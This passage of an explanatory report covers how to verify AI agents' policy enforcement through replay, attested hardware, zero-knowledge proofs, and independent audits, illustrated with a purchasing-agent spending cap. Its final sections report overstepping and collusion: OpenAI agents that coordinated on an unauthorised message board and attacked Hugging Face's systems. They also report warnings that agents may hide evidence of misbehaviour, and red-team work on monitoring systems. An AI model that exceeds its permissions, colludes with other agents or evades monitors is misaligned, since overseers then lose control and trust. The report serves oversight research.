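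A regulator could apply this to the purchasing company through a few conditions. Each approved supplier would send a monthly list of order numbers, dates and prices directly to the regulator's auditor. The company would have ten days to explain any order that appeared on only one side. If the company had lost part of its log, the auditor would report the loss as a failure of record-keeping, as Zhao recommends, not as proof that an order had broken the cap. The auditor would know whom to ask from the list of approved suppliers, but would still need the company's bank statements to find orders from suppliers not on the list.

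## Checking that the policy code ran: re-execution, attested hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Lists from suppliers can show an auditor which orders went out, but not whether the enforcement point checked them first. Take the order for forty chairs at €4,800, which the company's log marks "allowed" under version 3 of its policy. Let P₃ be the code of that version and x the inputs it read, such as the supplier and the price. The company claims that its enforcement point ran P₃ on x and got

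P₃(x) = allow

An auditor can run the policy code again, rely on a chip that signs a statement about which code ran, or check a zero-knowledge proof that the code produces the claimed output.

### Running the decision again

Re-execution, also called replay, requires the code, the inputs and the recorded decision. The auditor confirms that the code has the hash the company registered before 1 January, runs it on the inputs and compares the result with the recorded decision. If the log recorded "allowed" for a €7,200 printer, the rerun would return "block" and the auditor would find the error.

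The record has to include everything the rule reads. For the order of chairs, that means the supplier, the price and the list of approved suppliers as it stood that day. If the rule also set a daily limit per supplier, the record would need the total the agent had already ordered from that supplier that day.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a format for such records. Its system, AgentBound, checks each action against the authority delegated to the agent, the owner's own rules and the conditions of the site that would carry out the action. Each check returns permit, review or deny, and AgentBound applies the strictest result. For example, if the agent has authority to launch an advertising campaign but the owner's rules require a review, the campaign must wait for a person's approval.

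AgentBound then issues a governance receipt containing the action, the versions of the rules, a hash of the owner's rules, the separate judgements and the outcome. The agent signs the receipt, and the enforcement service countersigns both the contents and the agent's signature. An auditor who later doubts the decision can check the signatures, fetch the old rules and recompute the outcome.

Kaul and colleagues say this lets outsiders verify governance independently instead of having to trust it. That is true of the step from inputs to outcome, but the design assumes that nobody has compromised the enforcement service or its keys, that every action passes through the service first, and that the receipts reach a tamper-evident log. If the purchasing company runs the service, its regulator has reason to question these assumptions. Kaul and colleagues have not yet published any test results.

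A perfect match shows that the recorded decision was correct, but not that P₃ produced it. If someone switched the check off in January and the ordering software has marked every order "allowed" since, replaying the order for chairs will still return "allow", because €4,800 is within the cap. Only an order that P₃ would have blocked can reveal the fault, so an auditor with limited time should replay the largest orders and those from unusual suppliers rather than a random sample.

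*Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen et al., 2010) describes a more thorough method, which replays the whole computer. The software runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, while a monitor records every incoming message and every other unpredictable input, with its exact timing, in a tamper-evident log. The auditor feeds the log to a second machine with the approved software and compares the outgoing messages. Since the recorded inputs determine everything else the software does, a different message means the original machine was not running the approved software as claimed. Haeberlen and his colleagues used this method to catch players who had modified their copies of the online game Counterstrike.

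This would expose the ordering software that received a refusal too late and bought the printer for €7,200 anyway. If the approved software waits for an answer, replaying it produces no order, but the supplier has received one. The auditor needs the supplier's copy of the message to make this comparison, and still cannot detect orders sent from a machine without a monitor.

### Replaying a language model

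A rule that compares a price with €5,000 gives the same result each time it is run on the same price, but a language model can answer the same prompt differently, even with its deliberate randomness switched off. If the company enforces its policy partly with a model, such as the classifier that scores answers for harmful advice, re-execution may therefore give a different decision. With a threshold of 0.5, a change in the score from 0.4999 to 0.5001 turns "allow" into "block".

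*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites an explanation that the company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on demand. The batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and because the chip rounds after each step, the order affects the result. With three significant digits, for example,

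(1000 + 4) + 4 → 1000 + 4 → 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) → 1000 + 8 → 1010

A difference this small can change one word of an answer, and every later word depends on the earlier ones.

In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) repeatedly sent the same prompts to nine commercial and open models, most of them from 2025, and compared the answers character by character. Two answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 matched at 98.7 per cent of positions on average, compared with 16.9 per cent for Kimi K2.5 and 11.4 per cent for answers from different models. This measure can exaggerate small differences, because one extra letter near the start shifts everything after it, but the results show that an outside customer can't count on an exact rerun.

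Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that ordinary software gave identical results, bit for bit, when the rerun used the same type of chip, software versions, number format, division of the model among chips, and batch size. Most of these settings stay fixed while a server is running, but the batch size changes, so the operator has to record it for each pass through the model. Some routines for compressed models did not give identical results because they add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also reproduced the arithmetic of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so an auditor may not need the same chip, though most of those tests covered individual parts of a small model.

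Other engineers try to make the result independent of the batch. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, doing so slowed SGLang, a widely used program for running models, by about 34 per cent. *LLM-42* (2026) instead generates text at normal speed, recomputes it in a fixed arrangement and discards whatever doesn't match. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the layout of each batch and reports exact reproduction for five models on three types of hardware.

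Such modes need testing on the model in question. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared runs under different batch sizes and other server conditions. On Llama 3.1 8B, the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another common program, gave matching results in all 784 comparisons. On Gemma 3 4B, every deterministic mode they tried produced mismatches, and results from one vLLM configuration matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches. Their own system, also called Vosti, gave matching results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it is slower than the usual modes of either program. They also point out that a system can be perfectly repeatable and still run the model incorrectly.

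If exact replay is impossible, an auditor can send the model a set of test prompts and accept answers that are similar enough. Zhou shows that if a model passes n independent tests, then with confidence 1 − α, the share of prompts on which it would fail is at most

ε = 1 − α^(1/n)

With 200 tests and 99 per cent confidence, ε is about 2.3 per cent. The bound holds only if the test prompts resemble those the model receives in use. The tests would probably miss a model that someone had altered to misbehave whenever a prompt mentions a particular supplier. The bound also provides almost no information about a single decision, such as the approval of the chairs.

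### A chip that signs what it loaded

Replay can't show which code ran on the day of the order, but attestation can. An attestation is a statement, signed by a key held in hardware, about which software is running on a machine. For the order of chairs, it could work as follows:

1. An evaluator examines the code of version 3 and publishes its hash, m\*.
2. The company's server loads the enforcement point into protected memory, which the rest of the machine cannot read or change. The chip hashes what it loads. This hash, m, is the measurement.
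3. The enforcement point creates a key pair and keeps the private key inside the protected memory.
4. The auditor sends a random number n. The chip signs m, n and the new public key K with a key that its manufacturer built in:

   a = Sign(chip key; m, n, K)

5. The auditor checks the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that n is the number just sent, and compares m with m\*.
6. When the order for chairs arrives, the enforcement point signs "forty chairs, €4,800, version 3, allow" with its private key.

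The random number prevents the company from reusing an old attestation made when the server ran the right code. The key K connects the attestation to individual decisions. Unlike the company's ordinary signing key, the private key in the protected memory is available only to the measured code. If the hardware works as intended, the signature on the decision shows that this code approved the order.

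The measurement has to cover the policy's settings as well as the program. If the cap is in a separate file that the chip doesn't hash, the company could raise it from €5,000 to €50,000 without changing m. Every legitimate update also changes m, so someone has to examine the new version and publish its hash.

RFC 9334, published by the IETF in 2023, names the parties. The company's server is the attester. The service that compares the measurement with the expected value is the verifier, and the regulator, which acts on the result, is the relying party. The chip's manufacturer is an endorser, because it vouches for the signing key. A regulator without the technical staff to check measurements can leave that work to a specialist service, but then has to trust the service too.

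Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, shows how the relying party can make attestation compulsory. The system handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose software measurements appear in a public transparency log can read it. Apple publishes the software so that outside researchers can examine it. Suppliers could apply the same idea by refusing any order that lacks a signature from an attested enforcement point. However, Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the service, so the arrangement protects users better against a rogue employee than against Apple itself.

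The Linux Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects, is trying to standardise such evidence for agents. In August 2026 it took over governance of TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). A TRACE record links an agent's software and hardware environment to the policies it applied, the tools it used and the classification of its data. TRACE combines the roles in RFC 9334 with an IETF format for attestations and with SCITT, the system for logging signed statements. OPAQUE, a company that sells protected computing, developed the specification with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and a research institute. TRACE's reference software had almost 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but downloads don't show how many companies use it for verification.

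An attestation of the enforcement point is no evidence about an order that the agent sent by email, so OPAQUE's chief executive went too far in telling Infosecurity Magazine that with TRACE, people could "prove what they [the agents] actually did". Similarly, Zhou points out that an agent can gain a new tool without any change to its program or the program's hash. Zhou proposes putting a hash of the complete list of tools in the agent's certificate and refusing access if the list changes.

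The regulator also has to trust the chip maker. If the manufacturer's signing keys leak, or the chip has a flaw, someone could sign a false measurement. In October 2025 researchers published two physical attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that recovered attestation keys from servers in their possession. The attacks broke the guarantee that a valid attestation comes from genuine protected hardware. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks to be outside what these chips protect against. This is a serious gap if the company being checked keeps the server in its own building. Renting the server from an independent cloud provider would reduce the risk.

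A genuine measurement identifies the code but does not show that the code is good. Attestation could have shown whether FTX was running the code it had published. But if the published code had contained the alleged exemption for Alameda, the measurements would still have matched.

### Proving the price is within the cap without revealing it

The company may not want to show the auditor its prices. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It has four parts:

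- The commitment is like a sealed envelope around the price. It hides the price but prevents the company from changing it later.
- The statement is the public claim, here that the price in the envelope is between €0 and €5,000.
- The private input is what only the company knows, here the price and a random number used to seal the envelope.
- The proof is the data that the auditor checks.

Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a system that proves statements of this kind. It uses Pedersen commitments, which rely on two public points, G and H, on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add such points or multiply them by whole numbers, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result to the multiplier. To commit to a price v, the company picks a random number r and publishes

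C = vG + rH

For the chairs, C = 4800G + rH. The commitment hides the price because every other price would give the same C with some other r. It also binds the company, which can't feasibly find a second price and random number that give the same C.

The auditor can calculate a commitment to the amount left under the cap without knowing the price:

D = 5000G − C = (5000 − v)G − rH

For the chairs, D contains 200. The company then proves that C and D each contain a number from 0 to 8,191, which is the range of a 13-digit binary number. If the price were €7,200, D would contain −2,200. The arithmetic wraps around at a very large prime, so −2,200 becomes a number with more than seventy digits and fails the range test. The range test on C rules out a negative price.

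To prove the range, the company writes the price in binary (4,800 is 4,096 + 512 + 128 + 64) and commits to each binary digit separately:

Cᵢ = bᵢG + rᵢH

The company chooses the random numbers so that these commitments, multiplied by 1, 2, 4 and so on, add up to C. If every digit is 0 or 1, the number that the thirteen digits represent cannot exceed 8,191. When bᵢ is 0, Cᵢ equals rᵢH, and when bᵢ is 1, Cᵢ − G equals rᵢH. To prove that a digit is 0 or 1, the company therefore has to show that it knows the multiplier of H for either Cᵢ or Cᵢ − G, without revealing which.

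For a single point X = rH, a method by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr does this in three moves:

1. The company picks a random w and sends A = wH.
2. The auditor replies with a random number e.
3. The company sends z = w + er, and the auditor checks that zH = A + eX.

A company that didn't know r could prepare an answer for one guess of e, but if it could answer two different values of e for the same A, it could calculate r from the answers. The auditor doesn't learn r, because the unknown w masks it. To show that a binary digit is 0 or 1, the company runs two such proofs at once, one for each value. The protocol lets it fake one of them, and the auditor can't tell which. The company can also compute e as a hash of the earlier messages, so that it needs no reply from the auditor and anyone can check the proof later.

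A simple 32-digit binary range proof of this kind took Gopalakrishna about 0.75 seconds to create and filled 28.3 kilobytes. A newer method, Bulletproofs, cut this to 6.2 milliseconds and 608 bytes, and verification took 1.0 millisecond. These figures are for one range. The cap needs two, so proving them separately would take about twice as long. The hash also covers the order number, the policy version and a number used only once, so the company cannot attach the proof for the chairs to the order for desks.

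The proof shows that the committed price is within the cap, but not that it is the real price. The company could commit to €4,800 and pay €7,200 for the desks. Gopalakrishna treats this as the method's main limitation and suggests that the source of the figure should sign the commitment. In a purchase, that could be the supplier. The company would show the supplier v and r, and the supplier would confirm that they match the invoice and sign C. The auditor would then know that the real price was at most €5,000 without learning what it was.

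If no independent source will sign, the company could generate the commitment in attested hardware. Gopalakrishna built a version in which the attestation contains a hash of the commitment and the proof depends on the attestation, so nobody can replace either one. The tests used a simulated chip, so they show that the software works but not that it is secure. Even real hardware would identify only the program that read the price, not where the price came from.

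### From a spending cap to a whole policy

*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and six colleagues, applies commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to decisions by governments and companies. The aim is procedural regularity, meaning that the decision maker fixed its rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone. The decision maker first publishes a commitment to the rule, then gives each person affected a proof that the committed rule, applied to that person's data, produced the announced decision. A tax authority could use this to show that it had not singled someone out for an audit, without revealing its selection criteria to people who might evade them.

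If its liquidation rule were secret, an exchange like FTX could commit to a rule that exempts one account, and then give every customer a valid proof that it had followed the rule. To show that it had not done this, the exchange would also have to prove that the rule makes no exceptions for named accounts, or let an examiner read it.

A proof system works with equations, so someone has to translate the policy into them. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, sets out a translation in which 0 means true and any positive number means false. "a equals b" becomes (a − b)², "and" becomes addition and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose the approved suppliers are numbers 101 and 205. For an order from supplier s at price v, the company's policy becomes

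f = (s − 101)² × (s − 205)² + R(v)

where R(v) is 0 if the price is within the cap and 1 if it isn't. For the chairs, from supplier 205, f is 0. For a printer from the same supplier at €7,200, f is 1. For chairs from supplier 206, f is 105² × 1² = 11,025. The company attaches a proof that f = 0 to each order, and the recipient rejects orders without one. Gabbay calls this a certificate of validity and notes that it does not show that the formal policy is the right one. A policy with no agreed test, such as a ban on harmful advice, has no such equation unless someone first replaces it with a narrower rule.

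*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) describes a small working prototype. It produces a proof that an agent knows its own secret key, that its plan matches a published hash, and that the plan and the agent's private attributes satisfy a policy. With 531 equations, creating a proof took about 352 milliseconds and checking it about 309, including the time to start the program. The proof system requires a one-time setup, and anyone who kept the secret numbers from that setup could forge proofs. The proof also doesn't include the policy version, so an auditor would need another way to know which verification key belongs to each policy version.

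Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández stress that a proof of authorisation does not prove execution. The company could prove that version 3 allows an order for forty chairs at €4,800, but its ordering software could then order desks instead. Preventing this requires evidence from the moment of execution, such as an attestation or a receipt from the supplier.

Proving what a language model did takes much more computation than proving a rule. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. The proof took 388.3 seconds to create and 2.36 seconds to check. Gopalakrishna gives about 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately so that several machines can share the work. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports between 15.7 and 130.6 seconds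 for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but these figures are for training a model, not generating an answer, and some are interpolated.

Lighter checks avoid most of this overhead. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also describes a protocol that commits to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens only selected paths through the model. An auditor can check these paths in about 12 milliseconds, but each proof takes up about 3.4 megabytes. *TensorCommitments* (2026) adds about 1 per cent to the running time of a model with 13 billion parameters. On these figures, regular checks of model outputs look practical, though opening selected paths gives an auditor weaker evidence than a proof of the whole calculation.

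### What each method establishes

None of the three methods covers an order that bypasses the enforcement point. For an order that passes through it, they compare as follows.

| | Re-execution | Attested hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it proves about the chairs | Version 3 gives "allow" for the recorded inputs | The measured code approved the order | The committed price satisfies the encoded rule |
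| Whom the auditor has to trust | Whoever recorded the inputs | The chip maker, the evaluator of the code and whoever has physical access to the server | Whoever encoded the rule and whoever vouches for the committed price; for some systems, also whoever ran the setup |
| What it costs | Almost nothing for a rule; about as much as the original run for a language model | Suitable chips, an examination of the code and a new measurement after each update | Milliseconds for a simple rule; minutes for a full proof of a small language model's answer |
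| What it leaves out | Whether the code ran at the time, and whether the inputs were true | Whether the inputs were true, and whether other software obeyed the decision | Whether the committed price was the real one, and whether the order sent was the one proved |

Proofs of a language model's computation would not be worth their price to this company, because a few lines of code decide whether an order is within the cap.

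The cheapest useful check would be to replay its largest orders using prices from the suppliers' lists. Attestation becomes worthwhile if the regulator also needs to know that the policy check was switched on throughout, and zero-knowledge proofs become worthwhile if the prices have to stay confidential.

### One unverifiable agent in a chain

Several agents may have contributed to the order that the enforcement point checked. Suppose a manager asks a purchasing agent for desks. The purchasing agent asks a comparison agent to find an offer, and an ordering agent places the order. Zhou proves that if one agent in such a chain is unverifiable, nobody can verify that the later agents' outputs follow from the manager's request, even if each later agent passes its own check.

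Write the chain as

v₀ → v₁ → v₂ → v₃

where v₀ is the manager, v₁ the purchasing agent, v₂ the comparison agent and v₃ the ordering agent. Suppose an outside vendor runs v₂ and offers no replay, attestation or proof. It reports that twelve desks cost €600, although the supplier's price is €7,200. An auditor who replays v₃ finds that it handled the report correctly, and the enforcement point was right to allow an order for €600. But the auditor can't tell whether v₂ ran its declared model or something else, so the correct steps that followed may rest on a false figure. The same reasoning applies to any agent that receives its input from v₃.

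A missing record has a similar effect. To replay v₃, the auditor needs the message that v₂ sent it. Zhou has the sender sign a hash of each message so that the recipient cannot later invent a different input. If the signed hash is missing, the auditor has no reliable input for the replay.

Zhou recommends using the most repeatable models in the middle of a chain and the least repeatable ones only at the end, where no other agent depends on them. If an unverifiable agent has to come earlier, the chain needs a checkpoint after it, such as attested hardware, a second run of the task or approval by a person who looks up the price of the desks.

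The result is a bigger problem for claims about how an order came about than for claims about the spending cap. If the enforcement point takes the price from a quotation signed by the supplier, the comparison agent's report no longer affects the cap check. The enforcement point would refuse the order quoted at €7,200, and an auditor could verify that refusal without knowing anything about the agents that proposed the order.

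## Independent auditors, testers and investigators

A regulator may lack the time and skill to replay decisions, check attestations and match orders against suppliers' lists, but it can rely on outsiders to do this work. An auditor compares a company's claims with its records and systems, a tester tries to get a system to break its own rules, and an investigator works out what happened in a particular incident. The regulator then has to trust the outsider instead of the company, which helps little if the company controls the outsider.

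Suppose the purchasing company brings in an audit firm to confirm that it enforced its €5,000 cap from January to March. The firm's independence depends on four questions:

- Who appoints the auditor? A company that makes the choice can look for a firm known for lenient reports.
- Who pays? A firm that depends on the company's fees risks losing them if it reports a failure.
- Who controls access? The company could hand over its log but withhold its bank statements.
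- Who decides what the auditor publishes? The company could remove the finding that its agent bought desks for €7,200 and release the rest.

Limited access can undermine an audit even when the auditor is otherwise independent. An auditor may be appointed and paid by the regulator and free to publish anything, but it will still miss the desks if the company shows it only the log.

### The Gujarat experiment

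The effect of how auditors are appointed and paid has been hard to measure, but researchers measured it in an experiment with factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit yearly pollution audits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300), less than it cost to take and analyse the samples. Some auditors had apparently stopped taking samples.

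Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010. The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. Random assignment put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
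2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work at an average plant. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, at the same points in the plant and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen but not when.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

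Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the re-checks | 55.7% | about 61.5% |
| Further readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | about 5.4% |
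| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to the re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported almost three quarters of the plants as just below the limit, at between 75 and 100 per cent of it, where a plant complies without looking suspiciously clean. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent.

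In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more violations when the plant had neither chosen nor paid them, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

The plants also polluted less. A survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. These plants were most at risk from an accurate report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

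Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. They also warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### From factory chimneys to spending caps

The figures from Gujarat show how much a favourable audit is worth to a regulator. Assume that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation. Then the chance that a reading above the limit still got a favourable report was

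old system: 28.8 / (100 − 55.7) ≈ 0.65

new system: 5.4 / (100 − 61.5) ≈ 0.14

The likelihood ratio of a favourable report was therefore about 1.5 under the old system and 7.1 under the new one. If audits of spending caps had the same error rates, a favourable report would raise the regulator's confidence in the purchasing company from 80 per cent to about 86 per cent under the old system and about 97 per cent under the new one.

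Both settings have the same conflict of interest and the same remedy. A regulator could collect a fee from every company that runs purchasing agents, use the money to pay auditors, and assign the auditors to companies at random.

The re-checks are harder to copy. A college could measure the smoke from the chimney again, but nobody can now observe whether the company's check was switched on in February. A second auditor who reads the same incomplete log will also miss the desks, so a useful re-check needs a different source, such as the suppliers or the bank. Such a re-check would test the company's log as well as the auditor's diligence.

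Gujarat also had dozens of certified audit firms that took the same kinds of measurement at every plant. An auditor of software may need weeks to understand one company's systems, and would waste that effort if the regulator replaced it every year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client takes a lot of work.

Finally, the regulator in Gujarat used its powers. In the year before the experiment, it had the water or electricity cut off at least once at about 10 per cent of the plants. A more truthful audit may not make a company's cap more reliable if the company faces no consequences when the cap fails.

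### One day or a whole quarter

An auditor can examine whether a control is well designed on a particular date or whether it operated throughout a period. In SOC 2, a common type of audit for companies that handle other companies' data, the first examination produces a Type 1 report and the second produces a Type 2 report.

Suppose the auditor visits the purchasing company on 20 February, reads the code of version 3, tells the agent to order a printer for €7,200 and sees the enforcement point block the order. This is good evidence that the check worked that day, but weak evidence that it worked on 3 March, because an employee could have switched it off in between. The company could even have switched it on just for the visit. Plants in Gujarat had the same opportunity, since they knew when the auditors would visit and could run their filters on those days.

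To cover the whole quarter, the auditor needs evidence from throughout it. It could send unannounced test orders on random days, examine every change to the software's settings, and compare the orders the software allowed with the payments made. Even then, it has to keep up with new threats. DigiNotar, for example, had passed its audits before intruders used its keys.

A tester can find weaknesses that ordinary use would never reveal. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has found such weaknesses in systems that AI developers use to monitor their own agents. According to METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks in 2026 attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic earlier that year, with a similar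 result.

Independent testers can refute a claim that nothing gets past a monitor by finding a way past it. Their finding does not show whether any agent had already used the same weakness. Investigators would have to check the logs to learn that. If the testers find nothing, the result is hard to interpret, because they may have lacked time or imagination.

### How many orders to check

Auditors often check a sample instead of every record. If a share p of all actions breaks the rule and the auditor checks n actions at random, the chance of finding at least one breach is

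1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a large retailer's agents place a million orders a year and 0.1 per cent of them break its spending cap. Then

1,000 checks: 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

3,000 checks: 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

An auditor who finds no breach in a sample of 3,000 orders can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 0.1 per cent of all orders broke the cap. That could still be a thousand orders, so the audit would not establish a claim by the retailer that it had enforced the cap on every order.

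The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every breach it looks at. That is realistic for prices but not for harmful advice. If reviewers notice only half of the breaches in their sample, 3,000 checks find one with a probability of

1 − 0.9995³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

and the auditor needs about 6,000 checks to get back to 95 per cent.

Above all, the auditor must draw the sample from all actions, for example by using payments or suppliers' lists, because a sample drawn from the log cannot include an order that is missing from it.

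Sampling makes sense when each check takes a person's time, such as telephoning a supplier or judging an agent's advice. A computer can compare all 640 prices with the €5,000 cap in an instant, so sampling them would only introduce errors. If one of 641 orders broke the cap, a random sample of 60 would have about a 9 per cent chance of finding it.

### Assurance levels for AI developers

Debate about outside audits has centred on companies that develop advanced AI, which also run large numbers of agents. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels that describe how much an auditor of such a company takes on trust.

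| Level | Basis of the auditor's conclusions | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly the company's own information, often about a single system | A starting point for developers of advanced AI generally |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions, and a wider range of systems and processes | Research and early trials, since it is not yet feasible |
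| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Research and early trials, since it is not yet feasible |

An auditor of the purchasing company who read the log and interviewed the IT manager would be working at roughly the first level. One who also obtained the bank statements, the code and the suppliers' lists would be closer to the second. To reach the fourth, an auditor would have to rule out a secret second agent with its own bank account, and nobody can yet do the equivalent at an AI company.

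To make auditors more independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties and to wait before joining a company they have audited or auditing a former employer. Standard terms would make it harder for companies to seek out a lenient auditor. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, similar to the re-checks in Gujarat. Several of the paper's many authors work for METR and other organisations that assess AI companies, so they have experience of such work and an interest in the demand for it.

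According to the paper, an audit's conclusions should also expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true. For example, a report on the purchasing company's version 3 would lapse once version 4 came into force.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' cybersecurity skills. The case shows how much outside investigators can establish when the company they are investigating invites them in.

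OpenAI gave its account in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). On 20 July OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, and moved to contain them.

Three outsiders then looked into the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises and later invited them back twice, which made six days in all. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

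METR's *Brief independent investigation*, published on 26 August 2026, reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

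The messages are strong evidence that the agents cooperated, because the investigators did not have to rely on OpenAI's description of what the agents wrote. The conclusion about motive is less certain, because the investigators had only six days to interpret a huge amount of text. If three people had read for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each message or file.

They therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He added that no good methods existed for understanding the aims of many agents working together.

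Another weakness is that the investigators depended on OpenAI's records. Hugging Face could confirm from its own systems that an attack had taken place, but it could not see the messages that the agents exchanged inside OpenAI. If some of those messages had been missing, the investigators would have needed another copy to notice. Even an honest company's records could be incomplete. METR warned in October that agents may begin to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and said that developers should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most important security systems.

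The investigation also covered only one incident. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Investigators whom a company invites to study one incident cannot test that allegation unless they can also look for other incidents.

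The investigation does well on pay, one of the four questions about independence. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for such work, although companies give it free use of their models. It also describes the investigation as a partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI decided whether to give the investigators access and for how long.

### What METR asked for, and what developers agreed to

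METR had already had better access in a less urgent setting. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint assessment of the risks from agents they use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the assessment as giving METR more direct access to confidential information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluations had. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had already mentioned AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

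On 14 October 2026 METR published a more ambitious proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which divides the work into three parts. The first is to examine a developer's internal incidents and assess whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse behaviour, since a model that has learned in training not to get caught can look like one that behaves well. The second is to assess whether the developer's agents could get away with serious harm. The third is to measure how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research.

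METR wants outside researchers to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying the same question. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR also asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access.

Private interviews are useful because employees may know about failures that left no record. An auditor could read the purchasing company's log for a month without discovering the branch office's agent, but an employee might mention it early in an interview.

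Anthropic announced the next day that it had given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal systems, much like what its own risk assessment staff have. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models remain off limits. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

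Other evaluators have less freedom. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, which includes the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, can conduct only narrow investigations and need the company's approval before they publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four assessors, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro reports that METR will assess both the alignment of OpenAI's models (whether they do what their developers intend) and its monitoring. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for models that try to subvert their own controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

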